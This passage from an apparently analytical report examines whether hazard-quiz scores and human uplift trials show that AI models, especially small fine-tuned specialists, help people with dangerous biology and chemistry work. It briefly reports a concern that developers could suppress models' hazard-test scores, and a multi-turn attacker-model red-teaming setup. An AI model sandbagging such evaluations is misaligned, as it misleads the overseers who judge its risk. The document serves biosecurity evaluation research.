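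Huang and colleagues found a similar improvement when they trained small models on requests paired with working code for two common chemistry resources. Llama 3.1 8B's performance in using them improved by more than 50% in relative terms. A 50% relative gain could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 50% to 75%, which would have very different consequences for a user.

Practice can also help without changing the model's parameters. Zhong and colleagues had five models write notes on their experience of 28 brain-scan tasks to consult later. The notes raised every model's score on those tasks by 0.07 to 0.25. On 28 new tasks, the effect ranged from a small loss to a gain of 0.13. Gains on the practiced tasks did not reliably predict gains on the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.726 to 0.976 on the practiced tasks but fell from 0.821 to 0.798 on the new ones.

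Notes from stronger models can also help weaker ones. GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open-weight model, scored 0.363 on the new tasks with its own notes and 0.452 with notes from either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. So an estimate of what a small model can do depends partly on whether it has notes from stronger models.

### Tuning on facts and tuning on tasks

Fine-tuning a model on chemistry papers trains it to predict the next word of a paper. The model may learn facts and some procedures this way, but it isn't trained to call a program, read an error message or decide when to stop. Fine-tuning on completed tasks does train it to do these things, as long as the examples include them.

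Training on tasks doesn't always work. The chemistry examples greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B, but the hacking puzzles barely improved gpt-oss, probably partly because the two models started from very different levels. The original Llama put only 76% of its multi-step tool calls in the right format, and training raised this to 99%. Format errors are easy to fix, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training in using tools. The chemistry model's test questions were also similar to its training examples, whereas gpt-oss trained on easier puzzles and was tested on professional ones and whole networks. DR Tulu may also have struggled with a new kind of task.

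Factual knowledge can still help an agent. The open-weight models in NIBench improved greatly when they had a written protocol, so a lack of procedural knowledge probably limited them. A model that had learned the right protocol in training might get some of the same benefit, but it would have to recall the whole procedure when needed and adapt it to the data, which is harder than following written instructions. The LabBench agents had trouble even when the task included all the evidence they needed.

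None of the studies in this section directly compared training on papers and textbooks with training on records of completed tasks. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same small model, one on each kind of material, with the same amount of computing. Both copies would then take a knowledge quiz and attempt a set of unfamiliar tasks, with and without a protocol. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of versions of Thoth, where training on questions and answers alone did not improve the model's protocols.

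Without such a comparison, a quiz score could lead testers to overestimate or underestimate how well a model completes tasks with tools. The chemistry specialist that went from 40% to 60% on WMDP might be no better at these tasks. Another copy, trained only on records of tool use, might become far more capable at them while still scoring 40% on the quiz.

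## Whether people complete more with a model's help

Published trials comparing people with and without a model's help have used general-purpose models from leading AI companies, and none seems to have tested a small open-weight model fine-tuned on a hazardous subject. Companies that release open-weight models have published particularly few trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed one trial by Anthropic but none by DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI.

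The trials are still relevant to specialist models because they show how far a strong model's quiz performance translates into help for its users. If novices complete little laboratory work with a model that outscores virologists, a weaker model with a good quiz score probably won't help them more, unless its narrow training happens to fix whatever held the novices back.

### Scoring written plans

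In the early trials, people wrote plans and graders scored them. In a trial RAND published in 2024, experts, students and novices planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The models made little difference. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts gained 0.88 points from using GPT-4 and the students 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Some of the difference between the two studies may be because OpenAI's participants used a research version with fewer safeguards, while RAND's used versions that sometimes refused to answer.

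In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that the people with Claude did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation. Anthropic ran two more trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with PhDs did significantly better with a model than with the internet alone, though even the best plans weren't fully workable.

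With eight to ten people in a group, one or two unusually able participants can change the average a lot.

### Novices on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran the largest public study of computer tasks. They used eight sets of tasks and two groups of novices.

Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using several language models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds, who could program in Python, did the longer tasks. Each typically did one task, either with or without models.

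People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The table shows three of the larger gains and the exception, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| ABC-Bench, one programming task | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Experts using the internet had scored 0.222 on the virology test and 0.310 on the pathogen test. Novices with models beat them on both, but the novices could take much longer than the 15 to 30 minutes the experts had for each question.

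The overall estimate comes from few people relative to the number of answers, because six of the eight task sets depend on the same ten participants. Their many answers reduce the effect of luck on individual questions, but another ten people might use the models much better or worse. Some participants had already worked on evaluating language models, unlike most novices.

### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

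Zhang and colleagues summarize their result as novices being 4.16 times more accurate with models, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, which isn't the same as a ratio of success rates. If p is the probability of success, then

- odds = p / (1 − p)
- odds ratio = odds with the model / odds without it

In the study, novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without models and just over 17% with them. A 5% chance of success has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of about 18%. Novices with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often, rather than four times, and still got more than four out of five questions wrong.

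The two measures are close here because success was rare. If novices had been right half the time on their own, the same odds ratio would have put them at 81% with the model, only 1.6 times as often.

The same problem affects a result in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9). That could mean a rise from 2% of people succeeding to about 9%, or from 20% to 54%, depending on how many could do it unaided. The odds ratio is good evidence that models helped people write protocols, but we need the unaided rate to know how many more people succeeded.

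On the virology test, novices without models scored 5.1%, about what they would have scored by guessing. With models, their score was more than five times as high, but the gain of 23 percentage points better describes how much they improved.

### Passing on a model's answers

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using them scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Participants would have done better on these tests by submitting the model's answers unchanged.

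Novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, scoring 0.278 against the best model's 0.211. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model may be particularly useful on open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found its questions online, so this exception may not mean much.

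Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About 83% of participants with models tried to check the answers, but a novice who checks a correct answer may end up rejecting it. When participants reported 100% confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them.

Much of the gain in this study is therefore the model's own quiz score, minus the points users lost in getting answers from it. The study is a good test of whether novices can get answers out of a model, but a weaker test of whether those answers would help with anything else, because most of the tasks came from the same kind of question set that evaluators give to models directly.

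A fine-tuned model that scored higher on these questions would probably raise its users' scores too. Its lack of refusals might add little, because nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards on ordinary commercial models.

Long-Form Virology, a design task for experts, was the one task set where models didn't help. Several features of the study make this result hard to interpret:

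- The participants received the published paper that the task is based on. Scale Labs, the company's research group, thinks this probably reduced the benefit of having a model, because finding the paper is a large part of the work.
- The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants.
- Some models refused parts of the task.

The ABC-Bench result is evidence that models can help with long tasks as well as short questions, since the task took many steps and produced the largest gain in the study. But its output was a computer file, and a model can't do the physical work for someone at a laboratory bench.

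### Ten people in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had three days to complete a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without. Even if o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the group without o1, but it describes only one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two.

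The researchers helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for people working alone. The researchers' observations are more useful than these rates. In an early version of the study, a model that could take in video and speech kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The later version with o1 seemed to fix this, but participants complained that o1's answers were too long and slowed them down.

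From this experience, the researchers concluded that uplift studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance, because people vary too much and the studies will usually be too small. To show where people fail, they recommend dividing a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even those who failed an earlier one. This is good advice for a study of ten people, but we can't tell from description alone whether the group with the model would have done just as well without it.

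### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues, mostly from the research nonprofit Active Site, ran the much larger trial mentioned earlier from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

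Participants had goals but no instructions. They had to find a suitable procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The scientists who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks made up a core sequence that stands in for building a virus. These were keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The main question was whether people would complete all three. The table combines the trial's results with the rounded figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

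| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Joining DNA (molecular cloning) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without models and four with them. These numbers are so small that two more completions in the group with models would have put it ahead.

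Cell culture gives the best evidence that models helped. The difference between the groups had a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large in the models' favor would occur about 6% of the time if the models had no effect. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates for cell culture were 79.7% versus 62.5% (P = 0.025). I would not put too much weight on this difference.

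The researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, which makes one low P value less surprising. They also tested only for a benefit from models. Testing for harm as well would roughly double both P values.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of people with models than without them reached the step. These results depend on each other, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical analysis that allowed for this ordering gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further.

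### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues designed their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people in each group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected lower rates, 12% without models and 27% with them, but still a large gain.

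The tasks turned out to be much harder than that, with an unaided success rate of 6.6%. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to 12.4%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17.5%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

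The trial does provide good evidence against the gain the forecasters expected. By a rough calculation, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, so a true gain of 15 points is unlikely. The observed ratio of success rates was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a large reduction in success, no effect, and more than a doubling.

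To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks. Roughly, their statistical model works like this:

- log odds of success = participant's skill − task difficulty + benefit of having models on that task

The analysis allows the benefit to differ between tasks but assumes that the five benefits are related, so data from tasks with many successes can improve the estimates for tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated increase in success was 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that models helped at all was about 86%.

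This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it depends on the assumption that links the tasks. Most of the successes were in pipetting and cell culture. If models help people with simple techniques but not difficult ones, the combined estimate will be too high for the difficult ones. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the data, although the alternatives they tried gave similar overall results.

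Active Site's researchers and METR both regard the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025. It can't show that models are useless to novices, and it provides little evidence about newer models, experienced biologists, teams, or people with more than eight weeks. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next, so no one completed a project from start to finish.

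### Wrong advice in the DNA task

Molecular cloning was the only task in which fewer people succeeded with models than without them. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A computer can do this work, so a good model should have helped.

According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials chose the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which at first suggested that the rest had failed at the lab work, not at choosing materials.

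Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND from November 2026, checked the laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including some wrong ones, and then used a wrong combination. Going by each person's last attempt, the 77 people with models divide up as follows:

- 17 never requested materials.
- 27 used the wrong fragments.
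- 4 used the right fragments but the wrong method.
- 17 used the right fragments and method but did not succeed.
- 12 succeeded.

So 31 people made a wrong choice that lab skill could not have fixed. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original count implied a 21% success rate for the hands-on part.

Suppose better advice had led all 60 people to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded. That would be about 25 people, or 32% of the group, compared with the 18% who succeeded using only the internet. This estimate is generous, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues make the same point about the 41%, a figure for how high the hands-on success rate could be.

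In the conversation logs, the models often gave wrong advice. They also performed badly on poorly written prompts, so some of the failures could be attributed to either the user or the model. Hong and colleagues had noticed that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first requests sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right things.

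The breakdown covers only people with models, so we can't tell from it whether they made worse choices than people without models. But it shows that a lack of hands-on experience can't explain all of the low success rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but a novice needs more than better advice from a model, and 17 people failed even after making the right choices.

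### How much depends on hands-on skill

Before the reanalysis, some people thought the trial confirmed that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse, because reading instructions can't replace practice. Others thought the models of the time weren't good enough.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean very different things. They say a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without, but the judgment needed to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years to develop. They think only that judgment is a serious barrier, and that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it.

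They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still in high school, enter a synthetic biology competition each year. These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills. But most of those people had teachers and colleagues to correct them, so the numbers don't measure how fast somebody would learn alone.

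The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the novices managed cell culture with only the internet, although it was expected to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Success rates for virus production were much lower, at 12% and 18%. We don't know how many of those failures came from clumsy technique and how many from bad decisions, because only the cloning task has been analyzed in enough detail to separate the two.

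Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach some laboratory skills better than text. If so, a model could get much better at biology without getting much better at teaching someone to handle cells.

AISI is more optimistic about what models can do for novices. It reports that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of models did not predict success in cell culture. These findings may not conflict, because the tasks and models could have differed. AISI's summary gives no success rates, and the novices who used the model more may have succeeded because they were more determined.

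Automation could make hands-on skill less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into DNA experiments and run them on machines. The person making the request needs less practical expertise. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures, and Turner notes that the study did not measure how much such a system would help a novice.

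### Why good quiz scores didn't carry over

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons, besides hands-on skill and wrong advice, why models that did so well on biology tests helped so little in the laboratory.

Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may describe a failed experiment so vaguely that even a good model can't identify the problem. The novices in Zhang's study may have gained so much because they had the expert-written question in front of them and could paste it into the model.

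The other explanation is that participants may not have used the models well. For example, 40% never uploaded a photograph. However, participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more successful at cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the estimates are imprecise and people who are struggling may ask for more help.

The evidence for wrong advice is the most direct, since Rodriguez and colleagues could trace it in people's notebooks and conversations, but they did so in only one task. The advice on cell culture seems to have been good enough, and the models probably did help there. The main obstacle probably differed from task to task, and hands-on skill probably mattered in all of them.

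### What would change with a small specialist

No trial has tested this, so the following is inference from the trials of generalists and from the tests of small models described earlier.

Lack of hands-on skill would be about as much of a problem with a specialist model as with a generalist one, since neither can do the physical lab work. A specialist model that can't read images would be somewhat less helpful.

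Wrong advice would probably be a bigger problem. The small biomedical models in BioProBench left out most of the expected steps when they wrote protocols and couldn't tell right steps from wrong ones. Errors also compound over several decisions. Suppose a task requires three correct decisions, and a generalist gets each one right 90% of the time and a specialist 75%. The user would then get all three right 73% of the time with the generalist and 42% with the specialist. If 41% of people with the right plan succeed at the bench, as in the cloning task, the overall success rates would be 30% and 17%.

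Deferring to the model was a good strategy in Zhang's study because the models were usually more accurate than the novices. Deferring to a specialist model that makes more mistakes would hurt novices' results more.

Poor prompts would probably also matter more. The strong models of mid-2025 already had trouble with them, and a small model trained on research papers or exam questions has seen few vague descriptions of a problem written by beginners. A high quiz score wouldn't reveal this weakness, because quiz questions are clearly written.

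There are exceptions. A specialist model trained on the exact procedure its user wants to carry out could give better advice on it than a generalist would. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer system specialized in biology that their participants didn't use, as an example of how specialized training can reduce errors in sequence analysis and protocols. The user might also be an expert. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts seemed to gain more than students, and an expert could catch many of a small model's mistakes. METR considers trials with experts essential but expects them to be much harder to run.

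### How to test a specialist

A trial could answer the question directly by randomly assigning people to use the internet alone or with one of three models: a leading generalist, the specialist, or the small model the specialist was fine-tuned from. Comparing the last two groups would show what the fine-tuning added.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar design, but in programming rather than biology. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a piece of software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

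According to METR, most of the cost of a laboratory trial is fixed, and adding another model is easy once the participants are there. But each added condition leaves fewer people in the others. If Active Site had divided the 153 people in its trial among four conditions, each would have had about 38, and at a success rate of 6% only two or three people in each would have completed the core sequence.

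The choice of task affects this too. The Los Alamos researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can finish unaided, to leave room for a model to help. This works if the model helps a lot, but if it helps only a little, nearly everyone in every group fails and the trial yields almost no information. A task of medium difficulty, with scores for each step and for the time taken, would provide some information from every participant, including those who never finish.

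## When a quiz score supports a conclusion about threat

Until someone tests a specialist in a trial like this, anyone who calls one dangerous because of its quiz score is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The score reflects knowledge of the subject.
2. This knowledge is what the harmful task requires.
3. The model can apply it across the steps of the task.
4. The user can draw the help out of the model and check it.
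5. The help exceeds what the user could get elsewhere.

### Testing the premises

Careful testing can provide strong evidence that a score reflects knowledge. Shortcuts, fewer refusals and practice with the format can also raise a score, but testers can control for each of them.

Whether a quiz score measures the right knowledge depends on the quiz. By design, WMDP covers only material near the dangerous knowledge, while the Virology Capabilities Test is closer to the problems people face in a laboratory.

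There is little evidence that small specialist models can apply what they know over many steps. After fine-tuning, even the much larger gpt-oss did worse than human experts at troubleshooting, though it beat them on long-form threat questions. The open-weight models in NIBench lost much of their score when they weren't given a protocol.

Users also get less from a model than they could. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often scored lower than the models did alone. In the Active Site trial, many of the people who had models to help them chose the wrong DNA fragments.

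The last premise is probably the weakest one for the hypothetical chemistry specialist. Several general-purpose open-weight models score well above its 60% on the same questions, so a user who wants chemistry answers already has better sources. To meet the premise, the specialist would have to correctly answer questions that those models get wrong or refuse.

An argument that depends on five premises can be weak even if each one is plausible. If a reviewer gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The model could still be dangerous in a way the argument leaves out, for example if a user needs help with only one step, so the other 67% is not the probability that the model is safe.

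### Ten steps in a row

A small gain in reliability can matter a lot or hardly at all in a long task, depending on where the model starts. Suppose a task has ten steps, all ten must go right, and each goes right with probability p regardless of what happened in the others. Then

- P(whole task succeeds) = p^10

| Chance of getting each step right | Whole task, no retries | Whole task, one retry per failed step |
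|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 39% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% |

Without retries, raising the reliability of each step from 0.60 to 0.70 lifts overall success from 0.6% to 2.8%. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts overall success from 35% to 60%. The weaker model's success rate grows almost fivefold but rises by only about two percentage points, so a specialist could improve noticeably at every step and still fail nearly every attempt.

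Retries change this result. If the user can repeat each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, so its reliability rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^2. The weaker model's improvement then adds about 21 percentage points, and the stronger model's adds only about seven.

But a retry helps only if the user notices that the step failed. If users notice only half of the failures and retry each of those steps once, their chance of completing every step with the weaker model is 3.7% before its improvement and 11% after, instead of 17% and 39%. A novice with an unreliable model might notice even fewer.

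The assumption that steps are independent is also unrealistic. A user who misunderstands the goal may get several steps wrong for the same reason. Suppose half of users get each step right 50% of the time and the other half 70%. The average is still 60%, but overall success without retries is about 1.5%, more than double the figure in the table. Multiplying average reliabilities can therefore make a long task look harder than it is for the most capable users.

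We also can't use a quiz score as p. A rise from 60% to 70% on WMDP means the model picks the correct answer from four options more often, but none of the studies described so far measured how much such a rise changes the reliability of a step in a real task.

### Why a pattern across models can fail for a specialist

Generalist models with higher quiz scores also tend to be better at many other things. This may not be true of specialist models, so a specialist's quiz score may be a poor estimate of its practical ability.

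Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between the models. A model's general capability score is

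- capability score = sum over benchmarks of (weight × model's standardized score)

They then compared how this score and WMDP ranked the models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count more hazardous knowledge as less safe. The correlation for the GPQA science quiz was 0.777, so WMDP tracked general ability at least as closely as an ordinary science test did.

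Newer work finds a similar pattern on other benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared eight benchmarks and found a positive correlation in all 28 pairs.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and notes that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Rankings are more likely to differ between benchmarks when the models are of similar age. A fine-tuned model and its base model may differ by only a few days of training, so a correlation that depends on years of general progress is a poor guide to the difference between them.

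When a generalist model scores 60% on WMDP's chemistry questions, the score is also indirect evidence that the model can follow instructions, find errors and plan, because models at that level usually can. A specialist that reached 60% through a few days of training on chemistry papers may do those things only as well as a generalist that scores 40%.

Vocabulary tests work in a similar way. Children who do well on them usually read well, because both abilities grow with schooling and practice. A child who memorizes the 100 words on the test will get a higher score but probably won't read much better.

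The BioAlchemy experiments provide some evidence of this in fine-tuned models. Changing the training data moved a small model's biology quiz score a lot but hardly affected its score on protocol questions.

*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) examines BioReason and BioReason-Pro, models that answer questions with the help of data from separate biological models. Further training raised their accuracy, but the biological data contributed no more to their performance than before. In C2S-Scale, a different family of models, the biological input contributed more to the larger model's performance. A gain from fine-tuning may therefore have a different cause from a gain from a larger model.

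Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons that scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises all of those scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. The scores would look about the same in both worlds.

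Narrow fine-tuning can help distinguish these explanations because it trains one ability and not the others. If the contingent explanation is mostly right, a fine-tuned model's quiz score should rise without gains in its other abilities. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for this explanation in the Claude models of 2024 and 2025, which were unusually good at tasks that use tools but not at advanced math. It also thinks some skill probably carries over between tasks.

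Scores can also understate what a model can do. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low on its general capability index despite being very capable in their own field. So we shouldn't assume that a specialized model with poor general scores is bad at its specialty.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law a better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

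Models with higher quiz scores are usually more capable in general, but this may no longer hold for a small model that someone has fine-tuned to do well on the quiz.

Goodhart's original wording is more careful than Strathern's. He wrote that a regularity will *tend* to collapse, so training may still improve both the score and the ability behind it. The protocol-trained model Thoth may be an example, because its protocol writing and science quiz scores improved together. Goodhart's law is a good reason to recheck the correlation after fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that the specialist model learned nothing useful.

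A developer might also want a lower score. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* points out that as test results start to affect regulation and safety policies, a company could suppress its model's performance on a hazard test while the underlying ability kept growing. Training a model to score low could make the quiz as misleading as training it to score high.

### From a low score to safety

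Arguments that a developer can safely release a model are often based on a low score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) examines structured arguments of this kind, called safety cases. They often assume that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm.

The open-book experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is a problem for this premise, because their filtered models lacked the relevant biology knowledge but answered questions well when given abstracts that contained it. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to find the answer in the abstract, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

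This result is limited evidence of a threat. The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it, so the models mainly had to read the abstract, which the user could have done too. It would be more worrying if a model could adapt a long technical document to a user's situation, but this experiment didn't test that.

Still, a low closed-book score is evidence only about what a model has stored in its parameters. A tester who wants to know what a model can do for someone with a search engine should let the model search. The quiz would also have to cover knowledge the task requires, because a model could score badly on virology history and still be good at troubleshooting experiments.

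A score also depends on how much effort goes into the test. SecureBio says scores are typically lower bounds on ability, because better tools, better prompts or fine-tuning could raise them. With an open-weight model, other people can keep making these improvements after release, so a low score for the published version is weak evidence about the specialist models people will build from it.

Testing the task itself gives better evidence of safety, but it can take many attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a statistical test of whether a model's success rate is below a chosen limit. In the simplest case, the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening in n independent attempts is

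- P(no successes) = (1 − p)^n

To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time, we need 29 failures in a row. For a limit of 1%, we need 299. After ten failures in a row, we can only be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 26%. A long quiz can't replace these attempts, because answering 408 chemistry questions is not the same as attempting a task 408 times.

### Expert users and pairs of models

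Expert users make two of the five premises easier to satisfy. They can carry out many of the steps themselves, and they are more likely to notice bad advice. SecureBio guesses that the first people to misuse AI in biology will be those who were already almost capable of causing harm and got a little extra help.

A specialist model could matter a lot to an expert if it helped with the step they were weakest at. Suppose an expert gets nine steps right 95% of the time but the tenth only 10% of the time. The chance of completing all ten is about 6%. A model that raised the weak step to 50% would raise this to about 32%, even if it were useless for everything else. We couldn't tell from a specialist model's average score over hundreds of questions whether it could do this.

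An expert has less to learn from a small model and can find and understand the papers it trained on. The case for concern about experts depends on the model knowing something that they would otherwise struggle to find or work out.

A user could also combine a specialist model with a generalist one. To take a harmless example, a generalist could plan the repair of an antique clock and track progress, while a specialist trained on clockmaking manuals answered questions about one rare mechanism. Neither model would have to be good at the whole job. Dalal, Kasarla and Laino (2026) say in *Biorisk-gym* that the usual multiple-choice tests leave out such combinations, and that companies testing only their own models would miss them too.

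This is a real gap, but pairing the generalist with the specialist doesn't always help. The generalist may already know what the specialist knows, or may fail to catch the specialist's mistakes. Testers could compare three setups on the same harmless task: the generalist alone, the generalist with the specialist, and the generalist with a search tool for the documents the specialist trained on. If the last two did equally well, the fine-tuning would have added little beyond access to the documents.

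### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Dalal and colleagues distinguish between two uses of a test. We can be confident that a model isn't dangerous if it fails a rule-out test, and that it is dangerous if it does well on a rule-in test. A test can be good for one purpose and useless for the other. For example, a driving theory exam can rule out people who don't know what a stop sign means, but passing it doesn't show that someone can drive.

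Luca Righetti argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) that the usual tests are much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. When models pass knowledge questions, testers give them harder tasks, first troubleshooting protocols and then mentoring a layperson in a laboratory. Skeptics can still raise reasonable objections at each stage.

A low score on a hazard quiz can sometimes rule out danger from a model. The quiz has to cover knowledge the task requires, and the testers have to try hard to get the model's best performance and let it use the documents and tools a user would have. They should also decide in advance how low a score is low enough. WMDP meets few of these conditions when a model takes it closed-book. It also can't rule out danger from leading open-weight models, because they score too high.

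Quizzes are much worse as rule-in tests, because a high score directly supports only the first of the five premises, and sometimes the second. Righetti proposes a "gold standard" trial instead. Non-experts would have three months and $50,000 each to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. They would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment and learn the techniques themselves. He thinks a clear success could persuade decision-makers to accept costly safety measures, though he isn't sure whether a 5% success rate would be enough.

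The group without AI would be essential because, if most people in both groups succeeded, the threat would be serious but the model would have added little to it.

Dalal and colleagues tried to build a faster test than a trial. One language model played an attacker over several turns of conversation, another was the model under test, and a third judged its replies. In 14 of 36 conversations, the highest danger score came later than the first reply, so a test of only the first reply would have missed it. This was a student project with $15 of computing credits, and the researchers don't claim that the test can establish that a model is dangerous. A weak judge could also score advice highly when it sounds right but wouldn't work.

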